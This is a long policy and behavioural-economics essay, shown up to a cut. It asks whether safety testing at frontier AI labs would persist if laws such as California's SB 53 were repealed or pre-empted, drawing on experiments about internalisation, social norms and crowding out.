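# Do safety norms in AI labs survive once the regulation that created them is lifted?

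## What is being asked, and which rules could be lifted

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest frontier labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A safety framework states which dangers a company tests its models for, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Several proposals in the US Congress would override the law. If one passed and put nothing in its place, a lab that had tested every model before release because SB 53 required it to follow its published framework could stop testing without breaking any rule.

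If a law requiring safety testing is lifted, a lab might keep testing because its staff have come to think testing is right, or simply because the team and the tools are there. It might go back to what it did before the law. Or it might do less than before, if years of legal compliance had led its researchers to see safety as a job for lawyers. The US government withdrew one set of AI safety requirements in January 2025, and more may be withdrawn, so what labs do afterwards matters to anyone deciding whether a rule that may not last is worth passing.

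### Practices, norms and the ways a rule can end

A safety practice is something a lab observably does to reduce risk, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A safety norm is a shared expectation, within a lab or among labs, that people ought to follow such a practice. Either can exist without the other. A lab without the norm may keep testing because a large customer wants to see the results, and staff who agree that testing should come first may be overruled when a launch date is close. Outsiders can count practices, but they have to infer norms from evidence such as surveys or whether colleagues object when somebody skips a step.

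Even counting published frameworks needs care, because publishing a framework is much easier than acting on one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis of the federal proposals, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with the California law by publishing a framework that covers risk mitigation only in cursory and general terms. A tally of labs with published frameworks would count xAI the same as a competitor that spells out its tests and thresholds.

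Lifting, as used here, means the end of a legal requirement, and it can happen in four ways.

- **Repeal.** The body that made the rule withdraws it. Colorado did this in May 2026 to its AI Act of 2024, a law on algorithmic bias. The replacement mostly requires notices, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original act was not due to take effect until the end of June, so Colorado lifted its rule before anyone had to obey it.
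- **Expiry.** The rule carries its own end date. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill described below, a final emergency order against a dangerous model would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it.
- **Pre-emption.** Federal law overrides state law. The state statute stays on the books, but nobody can enforce it.
- **Non-enforcement.** The regulator stops bringing cases, or never starts. The duty remains, and a later official could revive it.

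People inside a lab may well react differently to repeal, expiry and non-enforcement. A repeal tends to come with an official judgment that the rule was a mistake, whereas an expiry need not. If a rule is still law but isn't enforced, a lab that drops the practice is breaking the law and risks enforcement later, so practices presumably fade more slowly in that case.

### Measuring what lasts

The three possible outcomes (the practice lasts, returns to its old level, or falls below it) can sit on one scale. The persistence share is the part of a rule's effect that remains after lifting:

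persistence share = (after − before) / (during − before)

Suppose labs tested 40% of their new models for dangerous abilities before a rule, 90% while it was in force, and 65% after it ended. The rule added 50 percentage points and 25 of them remain, so the surviving share of the gain is 25/50, or 0.5. If testing instead fell to 30%, 10 points below its original rate, the share would be −10/50, or −0.2. A share of 1 means the whole gain lasted, and 0 means testing returned to its original rate.

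The "before" figure should be replaced by the level of testing that labs would have reached without the rule, which changes over time. Testing might have spread anyway as models became more dangerous. If it would have reached 60% without the law, then the law added only 30 points, of which 5 survive, and the share falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Now suppose competition between labs would have cut testing to 20%. The fall to 30% then gives a share of (30 − 20)/(90 − 20), or about 0.14, so the rule did some lasting good, even though the simple calculation gave a negative share.

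Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, so they estimate it, usually from similar people or firms that the rule never covered. This is difficult for frontier labs because there are only a handful of them and the same laws cover nearly all of them.

The measure also misleads when the rule backfired. This sometimes happens because an outside penalty can weaken people's own reasons for doing the right thing, an effect known as crowding out. The denominator is then negative, so the same values no longer have their usual meaning.

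| Before | During | After | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 35% | 0.5 | The rule reduced testing, and half of the damage remains |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | −1 | The rule reduced testing; once it ended, testing rose above its old level |
| 40% | 42% | 50% | 5 | The rule did almost nothing, and the later rise probably has another cause |

So the three levels should come before the share. The date of the "after" figure also matters, because a share of 0.9 one month after a repeal may mean only that nobody has rewritten the release checklist yet.

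### The rules so far, and who could end them

The first binding federal rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety to share their safety-test results with the government before public release (Shepardson, 2025, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, Reuters). It also directed federal agencies to set standards for the testing. An executive order lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal this one as a hindrance to innovation, and President Trump revoked it on Inauguration Day, 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the duty to report test results. Some labs had been testing their models before the order, so continued testing after the revocation is weak evidence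 that the order left a habit behind.

State legislatures then began to regulate. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to release a report on each new model that includes the results of its safety assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), within 15 days. Bullock calls the law light-touch by design, and the description fits because each lab writes the promises that the law then holds it to. California's legislature could repeal SB 53, Congress could pre-empt it, a federal court could strike it down, or the state's attorney general could bring no cases under it.

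New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same core as California's law. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write more detailed rules, which California's law does not provide for.

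Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, starts at the same time and also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Bullock doubts that the audits will stay rigorous, because the lab chooses and pays its auditor, the statute requires only "generally accepted" standards in a field that has hardly any, and no agency has explicit power to fill in the detail. Auditors would then compete for clients by being less demanding. If that is right, the audits could become a formality well before anyone lifts the rule, leaving little of the practice to persist.

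The New York and Illinois laws could be lifted in the same ways as California's, but they could lose their force before labs have built any routine around them.

Outside the United States, the main instrument is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet certain duties, mostly documentation, and places heavier duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of those models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. As adopted, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to impose fines from a year later. Ending the duties would require a Commission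 proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, a far slower process than a president's signature. The Commission could, however, enforce them leniently.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The White House has tried to remove state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, argues that neither a president nor the commission has the power to override state laws this way, and at the end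 of November Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on either one's power as a possibility. The pressure may work without a ruling, since Colorado rewrote its act while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

A statute would settle the matter, and Congress has drafted several. In 2025 some members backed a moratorium that would have eliminated most AI-specific state laws and replaced them with, in Bullock's words, "essentially nothing". That would have been the purest case of lifting regulation. The 2026 drafts would take powers from the states in exchange for imposing federal duties on the labs.

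The best known is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. For three years it would pre-empt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not state laws on the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, labs with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and comply with a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and hire a federally licensed auditor, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Trahan's office prefers to say the draft would "federalize" the California,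 New York and Illinois laws, which is fair enough for those three, since most of a lab's obligations would stay the same under a new enforcer.

Commentators disagree about how many other state laws the draft would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says only that the wording could cover the three frontier laws and several others. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its wording. On that reading, the draft would also override a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and would block any stronger frontier law that a state might otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 or 2029. For this reason, Bullock judges the draft harmful on balance, despite considering its federal framework the best yet proposed. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly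 complained to Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor under state law into a federal ceiling.

In the official summary, the three-year limit applies only to the pre-emption clause. When the limit expired, the state statutes would become enforceable again unless their legislatures had repealed them. Unlike a lab facing outright repeal, a lab that expects a rule to return in three years has a reason to keep the staff and tools.

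Obernolte and Trahan then moved the frontier provisions into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft, the section has no end date. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether a law already in force, such as SB 53, would survive.

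The House of Representatives text would also give labs a year from enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but Section 9 sets no matching delay for the states. If courts read "new" broadly, labs could go up to a year without a federal or state requirement to have a framework. That would be an unusually clean test of whether they keep the practice without a law.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026 under the slogan "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By September, three senior senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a much stronger bill. It would require developers to design against catastrophic risk, let the government block the release of an unsafe model and, like Blackburn's draft, override state laws, according to a Reuters report relayed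 by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. No text had appeared by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

As of early December 2026, no pre-emption statute exists. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry last listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's revised outline, published on 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Who would decide whether a state law is more protective remains open. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change. An override of state laws with no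 federal rules to replace them looks unlikely for the next two years. Retreat by a state under pressure, defeat in court and lax enforcement all look more plausible.

### Labs answer to several governments

A lab freed from one government's rules may still be bound by another's. If Congress pre-empted SB 53, any lab offering a systemic-risk model in Europe would still have to test it under the EU's act. Those tests would also cover the same model when it is released elsewhere. Disclosure is easier to confine to one market, since a lab can report to the European Commission without informing officials in California. Foreign law would therefore probably do more to sustain testing than to sustain openness towards the public at home.

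The federal government also keeps powers that don't depend on safety statutes. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use entirely. The risk of similar action gives labs a reason to keep testing for dangerous abilities whatever happens to SB 53.

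Persistence is hard to observe because new rules followed soon after the old ones were lifted. Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, the EU's duties began a little over six months later, and California's followed five months after that. Labs could prepare for the EU's duties even before they began, because the EU had adopted its act in 2024. A lab that kept testing through the spring of 2025 may have been continuing an old habit or preparing for the duties that began in August.

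## What it means for a lab to internalise a rule

A lab that was still testing its models in the spring of 2025 may have had any of several reasons for doing so, and each would stop applying under different conditions. People internalise a rule imposed from outside when they come to follow it for reasons of their own. A government can then withdraw the rule without ending the practice. Internalisation is hard to detect while the rule is in force, because people who have internalised it behave the same way as people who merely obey it.

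### Degrees of acceptance

Psychologists often start from a distinction that Herbert Kelman drew in the 1950s and summarised in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). In compliance, people do as they are told to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, whether or not they agree. In identification, they go along to maintain a relationship with a person or group that matters to them. In internalisation, they accept the behaviour because it fits values they already hold. Compliance therefore depends on somebody watching and identification on the relationship continuing to matter, while internalised behaviour depends on neither.

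Kelman tested this in an experiment on Black college students in the United States, published in 1958. The students heard a recorded speaker argue that some Black colleges should stay all-Black even if the courts ended segregation. When the speaker controlled the college's funding, students expressed more agreement in a signed questionnaire, which the speaker would see, than in an anonymous one. When the speaker was a popular student leader, the students' agreement held up in the anonymous questionnaire but had faded when Kelman asked again a few weeks later. Only the students who had heard an expert on the subject still agreed.

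Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory turns the distinction into a four-step scale, from external to integrated motivation. The last column of the table below applies the scale to a lab.

| Motivation | Why an engineer runs a safety test | Likely course after lifting |
|---|---|---|
| External | A regulator could fine the company | Stops once nobody checks |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty if she skipped it | Continues for a time, but gives way under pressure |
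| Identified | She thinks the test catches real dangers | Continues unless she changes her mind about the test |
| Integrated | Careful testing is part of what she thinks a good engineer does | Continues even at some cost to her |

The terms are easy to confuse, because Deci and Ryan's "identified" motivation is close to what Kelman calls internalisation and has little to do with what he calls identification. Deci and Ryan also reserve "intrinsic motivation" for things people do because they enjoy them. Economists use it more widely, for anything people do for its own sake or because they think it right, without outside reward or penalty. The wider sense is more useful for labs, because the narrower one would exclude most safety testing.

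Both theories describe one person at a time. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how people also influence each other. She argues that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to. Somebody who would act the same way whatever others did or thought is following a personal moral rule. A social norm can therefore collapse as soon as people lose either belief, even if nobody's values change.

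Of the two beliefs, the one about what others do has more influence on behaviour. In experiments on sharing money that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published in 2009, some participants learned that most others thought one should share but that most had kept the money. These participants tended to keep it too. Staff who hear colleagues praise testing and then watch them skip it would probably skip it as well.

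### Three engineers and one test

Suppose Ruth, Owen and Petra work at the same lab and all run a required test before each release to see whether the new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Ruth runs it because the release tool rejects any model without an uploaded result. Owen runs it because everyone on his team does and would think less of him if he didn't. Petra would run it even if nobody else did.

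If the law is lifted, Ruth will keep complying until somebody edits the tool. That might take years, since nobody is paid to look for obsolete checks, or an afternoon if the check is holding up an important launch. Whatever she thinks of the test, her compliance depends on whoever maintains the tool and whoever can give that person orders.

Owen stops when he sees enough colleagues skipping the test, or when he comes to think that they no longer mind. Say he would give up once a fifth of his team had. An edit to the tool that freed a few people like Ruth could then be enough to stop him, and his stopping would push the next person closer to doing so. (Rival labs may tip one another in much the same way.)

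Petra's testing survives the repeal itself. It ends if she becomes convinced the test no longer detects anything useful, or that the models aren't dangerous in the way she feared. It also ends if she leaves or her managers take away the computing time she needs, even if she still believes in the test.

Habit is easily mistaken for Petra's kind of conviction. A habit is something a familiar setting prompts people to do with little thought, and it can outlast a law as long as the setting stays the same. A new job or a redesigned release process will break it, and the person may not notice. One way to tell the two apart is to watch how an engineer reacts when a colleague skips the test, since an engineer with only a habit has no reason to object.

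Fear of a lawsuit can also keep a lab testing after a repeal. People harmed by a model could still sue for negligence, and the lab's lawyers would find it hard to defend dropping a test that competitors still ran. This is compliance in Kelman's sense, with a court replacing the regulator as enforcer. It would end if Congress shielded labs from such suits, but Petra's reasons would still apply.

Labs don't hold values the way a person does, so saying that a lab has internalised a rule has to mean something about its people. A workable definition is that the people who control the practice would continue it without a legal requirement because they think it is right. These people include the engineers who run the tests, the managers who allot staff and computing time, and the executives who set release dates. A lab with a hundred engineers who believe in testing has not internalised the rule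 if its chief executive tests only to satisfy the regulator. Surveys of research staff could easily miss this because they don't cover executives.

### What past enforcement leaves behind in the laboratory

A rule might also turn people like Ruth into people like Petra by making them do the right thing for long enough. Economists have looked for this effect using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but whatever one player does, the other does better by defecting. Skipping a safety test is similar because the lab that skips it saves time, while others carry most of the risk.

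Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, had 96 people play about 50 rounds of this game in one of two settings. In the cooperative setting, each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round together, so keeping a partner's goodwill was profitable. In the uncooperative setting, the chance was only 1 in 8 and the gain from defecting was larger. Everyone then played several one-off games with anonymous partners, where selfishness carried no penalty. In one of these games, they received 100 units of money and chose how much to give to a passive stranger. People from the cooperative setting gave 22.7% on average, compared with 9.5% for people from the uncooperative setting.

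Differences in earnings can't explain the gap, because the researchers adjusted the starting sums to offset them. The gap also doesn't seem to come from gratitude towards fellow players, because giving still differed (27.4% against 16.5%) in a further online experiment with 237 people, where the recipients had taken no part in the first stage. In another experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour between others. This matters for safety norms, which depend on people objecting when a colleague cuts corners.

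These results favour persistence, but they don't show what share of the effect persists. The main experiment had no group that skipped the first stage, so we can't tell whether the cooperative setting made people kinder or the other setting made them meaner. The second stage also came straight after the first, and the incentive to cooperate was the prospect of dealing with the same partner again rather than a fine.

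Peysakhovich and Rand also gave everyone three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to measure how much they relied on intuition. The first stage strongly affected the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right. They conclude that people carry over an intuitive response, which careful thought can override. If so, the finding is discouraging for labs, because past rules should affect small daily choices, such as whether to report an odd result, more than the decision to release a model, which executives discuss for weeks while weighing the costs.

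In *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018) came closer to the case of a lifted rule by using fines. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new anonymous partner. Before each match, a random draw decided whether defectors would be fined in that match. The researchers could then compare people who faced the same rules in the current match but had faced different rules in the previous one.

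| | No fine in the previous match | Fine in the previous match |
|---|---|---|
| No fine now | 14% cooperate | 17% cooperate |
| Fine now | 41% cooperate | 52% cooperate |

If we take the level to be 14% before the rule, 41% during it and 17% after it, the persistence share is (17 − 14)/(41 − 14), or about 0.11. Roughly nine-tenths of the fine's effect disappeared when the fine ended.

The small remaining effect came from an unexpected source, the behaviour of people's previous partners. Once the researchers accounted for this, having faced a fine oneself made hardly any difference. Having a partner who cooperated raised the chance of cooperating in the next match by about 13 percentage points. Fines had affected later behaviour by making partners more cooperative, and people who were treated well then treated others well. The effect even spread indirectly, as people whose last partner had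 faced a fine in the match before were about 5 points more likely to cooperate. In terms of the three engineers, the fines didn't turn anyone into a Petra, but they gave people like Owen more cooperative partners for a while.

The same economists also found that past fines lowered cooperation in people's early matches (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2025, *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*). They attribute this to fines hiding people's motives. A partner who cooperates with no fine in place shows that the group contains cooperative people, but cooperation under threat of a fine reveals much less. A partner's past cooperation without a fine raised current cooperation by 10%, compared with a past defection without a fine. The increase was only 5% if the partner had cooperated under a fine.

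Owen would face this problem after a repeal. For years he has watched his colleagues run the test, but the law required it, so he can't tell how many are like Petra and how many like Ruth. Outsiders can learn more when a law leaves labs some discretion. Under SB 53, for example, they can at least see which labs promise more in their frameworks than the law requires.

All of this evidence comes from strangers playing for small sums for about an hour. Colleagues at a lab know one another, work together for years and talk about why they do things, which probably makes Owen's uncertainty less severe than in the experiment. They also have far more to gain from defecting.

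### Laws and repeals as signals

Owen acts on what he believes about other people, and some of those beliefs can come from the law. Legal scholars call this the expressive effect of law: people infer from a statute what others approve of, apart from the penalty attached. If that is right, people can also draw inferences from a repeal.

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, build a mathematical model of this effect. In simplified form, somebody does the right thing when

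v × e + y + Δ > c

Here c is the cost of the act to the person doing it, and y is the outside incentive, such as avoiding a fine. e is the benefit of the act to others, and v is how much the person cares about that benefit. Δ is the difference that doing the act makes to the person's reputation. It is large when hardly anyone does the act, because those who do win admiration, and also when nearly everyone does it, because those who don't are disgraced. It is smallest when both choices are common.

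A repeal sets y to zero. If nothing else changed, people with a high enough v would carry on and the rest would stop. But a government may know things that the public doesn't, so its choice of penalty can also change people's estimates of e and Δ. Bénabou and Tirole show that a government should set a tougher penalty than it otherwise would if it wants people to understand that an activity is very harmful, and a milder one if it wants them to know that nearly everyone already behaves well. After a repeal, engineers might therefore conclude that the danger was exaggerated, which would lower their estimate of e and weaken even Petra's reasons for testing. Or they might conclude that responsible labs test anyway, so a lab that stops will stand out.

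Strict rules can send bad news as well. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) in which pairs of players did best if both made an effort. When the experimenters imposed penalties for shirking, effort rose. When a third party who had watched the previous round chose to impose them, players who had been working hard took it as a sign that their partners were shirking, and worked less. (Crowding out is a separate effect, which needs no change in beliefs about anyone else.)

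The best-known evidence on real laws comes from the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision to legalise same-sex marriage nationwide. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed a group of 1,063 people five times between March and late July of that year. After the ruling, people believed that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not reliably change. In a separate experiment before the ruling, some people read an invented expert forecast that the court would rule in favour, and others read that it would not. The favourable forecast changed both perceived norms and personal attitudes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. The survey result is the better guide to what a law does because it measured responses to an actual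 ruling.

The effect was different when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed people after a draft of the decision leaked and again after its official release. Between the two surveys, respondents' estimate of the share of Americans who favour legal abortion rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points, which means perceived norms moved against the ruling. The researchers attribute this to heavy coverage of the opposition to it. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, members of the team suggest that people may learn more about norms from the public reaction than from the decision.

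Casoria, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), in *Perceived social norm and behavior quickly adjusted to legal changes*, questioned the same people in France every week for three months during the pandemic. As one might expect, both behaviour and the perceived norm shifted as soon as the government introduced distancing measures, and again as soon as it removed them. Governments tend to relax such measures when infections fall, so the second shift may partly have been a response to lower danger. Together with the abortion study, this suggests that a repeal weakens a norm if it passes without protest, but may even strengthen it if many people visibly object.

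### What the revocation of Order 14110 conveyed

President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) gives one justification for all the revocations, that the previous administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in the government, and offers no argument about AI. Three days later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called the Biden order "dangerous" and objected to its "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI".

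This was an attack on government control, and it left open whether safety tests were worth running. The word "unnecessary" fits either reading of a repeal, that AI poses little danger or that labs already take care. By June 2026 the message was clearer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) acknowledged that growing AI capabilities raise new national security concerns. It announced a classified process by which companies may measure their models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. It also ruled out reading the new order as authorising compulsory licensing. An engineer could fairly conclude that the government approves of some testing but doesn't want to require it.

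The revocation probably did little to change lab staff's estimate of the danger. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a policy conveys information only if the government knows something that others don't, and the people who build AI models know more about them than the White House does. Republicans had also promised the revocation months earlier, so it was hardly news. Staff know much less about how seriously rival labs take testing. If the revocation changed any of their beliefs, it more likely led them to think competitors would now feel free to cut back. Checking this would have required surveying lab staff before and after the revocation in January 2025, the method Tankard and Paluck used with the public.

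### Fair procedures and explanations

According to a long-standing claim, people internalise rules more readily if they think them fair, so how legislators make a rule may affect whether engineers internalise it. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had listened to them, treated them with respect and explained decisions than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

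Tyler and Steven Blader found a similar pattern when they surveyed employees about their companies' rules for *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005). Whether employees saw the rules as legitimate and consistent with their own values explained more of their reported rule-following than the threat of punishment did. Employees who thought their company's procedures were fair tended to view its rules more favourably in these respects.

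Both studies are mostly correlational, which is a serious weakness. People who already agree with a rule are likely to call it fair, and people who like their employer may describe both the company's procedures and their own conduct too favourably. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research on policing and concluded that it had not shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. Comparisons between places have the same problem. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own marriage laws. Having a say may have helped, but opinion may also have already been changing fastest in those states.

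An experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006), which Bénabou and Tirole also discuss, comes closer to identifying a cause. Players chose how much to pay into a common fund, under a penalty too small to make free-riding unprofitable. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the players had voted for it. Even here, fairness may not be the explanation. The more votes the penalty received, the more people expected others to contribute, and these expectations accounted for most of the difference. The vote had shown each player what the others were willing to do, and Owen lacks that information.

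An engineer at a frontier lab had no say in SB 53 and may never have read it. The people who draft the lab's safety framework do have a say in what it promises, and they may come to think of it as their own. The engineer encounters the rule as a release tool that won't let her proceed without a required test. Whether she learns what the test is for, or what it has caught, depends on her managers rather than on the legislature. Staff at one lab could therefore come to believe in the rule while staff at another treat it as a formality, even though both labs are under the same statute.

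## How outside control can weaken concern for safety

Staff who treat a rule as a formality might return to their old habits once it ends. Economists and psychologists have described a worse outcome, in which people voluntarily do less than they did before anyone required it. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, made the idea famous in 1970 by arguing that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) opens with an example from the White House, where the economist Thomas Schelling worked in the early 1950s. Staff there readily came back on Saturday mornings because they thought the work was important. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the Saturday meetings almost stopped.

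Applied to a lab, the crowding-out argument has four premises.

1. Researchers care about safety and would do some safety work even if nobody required it.
2. A rule gives them an outside reason to do that work.
3. The outside reason displaces part of their own.
4. The displacement outlasts the rule.

If all four are true, a lab can test less after the rule is lifted than it did before the rule took effect, which makes the persistence share negative. If only the fourth is false, the rule achieves less than it could have while in force, but testing returns to its old level once the rule is lifted.

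### Whose motives a rule could displace

Outside control can weaken concern for safety only in people who have some. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite experiments that measured people's generosity separately and found that incentives crowded out more of it in the people who were more generous. A law would therefore weaken motivation most in the labs that needed the law least because they already cared about safety.

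Many researchers at frontier labs say they care about safety, but much safety work is filling in forms and rerunning tests, which hardly anyone enjoys. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, compared interesting tasks with dull ones and found that rewards weakened motivation only for the interesting ones. For dull tasks, they argue, the challenge is helping people see why the work matters. An engineer can find a test tedious and still think it right to run it, and experiments with puzzles and drawing provide little evidence about that kind of motive.

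The second premise is weaker than it looks, because laws such as California's SB 53 bind companies, not individual engineers. Employers already paid engineers to run tests and could already dismiss them for refusing, so the law changes engineers' incentives very little. It changes more for a researcher who used to look into odd results on her own initiative and now has to log each one, and for executives, who previously had only their own judgment and the company's reputation to consider and now face a legal penalty. Crowding out is most likely in work that people used to do voluntarily and in decisions about release dates.

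### Four ways to lose a motive

Deci and Ryan's explanation starts from people's need to feel that their actions are their own. A researcher might probe a model for dangerous abilities because the problem interests her. If her manager then makes the probing compulsory, with a deadline and a form, she has an outside reason for doing it. As her sense of having chosen the work weakens, so does her wish to do it unasked. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment in which children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After the experimenters rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40% less often. The theory also allows for some controls to strengthen motivation by showing people that they are doing the work well.

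A control can also change the kind of decision people think they are making. An engineer who thinks skipping a test would wrong the people it might hurt doesn't work out how much skipping it would save. Once a fine applies, she may treat the choice as a business decision and compare the cost of the test with the size of the fine and the odds of getting caught. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked people to play factory managers deciding whether to honour an industry agreement on pollution. Participants who faced a weak sanction were more likely to see the decision as a business one than an ethical one, and they cooperated less than participants who faced no sanction. A heavy fine can still make someone who thinks this way comply. Lifting it would be especially damaging if she kept making the same comparison, because she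 would no longer have a penalty to weigh against the cost of the test.

The third mechanism depends on what people infer about whoever imposed the control. In a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003), an employer knows more than the worker about the task or the worker's ability, so the worker takes strong incentives as bad news about one or the other. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) found that people gave much less to a partner who had first ruled out their most selfish options. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment and found the same resentment, but it was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the control.

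In an experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes recount, Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) tested the effect of threatening a fine. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. For the same transfer, investors who threatened to fine a stingy trustee got less back than those who could have made the threat but didn't. Only a third of investors chose not to make the threat, and they earned 50% more than the others.

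This mechanism probably matters more between managers and staff than between legislatures and labs. A manager who starts logging an engineer's work after one missed test plainly doubts her, while a law that covers every large developer isn't a judgment about any particular engineer.

The fourth mechanism is a loss of credit, because once everyone must do the right thing, nobody can see who would have done it freely. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), assume that each person chooses how much of a good deed to do so as to maximise

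(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

The terms, applied to an engineer and safety testing, are as follows.

- a is how much testing she does, and C(a) is what it costs her in time and effort.
- v_a is how much she cares about contributing, and v_y is how much she cares about money.
- y is the outside incentive for each unit of testing. A fine for not testing works in the same way as a payment for testing.
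- E(v_a | a, y) is observers' estimate of her concern, given how much she tests and what incentive she faces. E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of her greed.
- μ_a is how much she wants to look public-spirited, and μ_y is how much she wants to avoid looking greedy. Both grow with the visibility of her actions.

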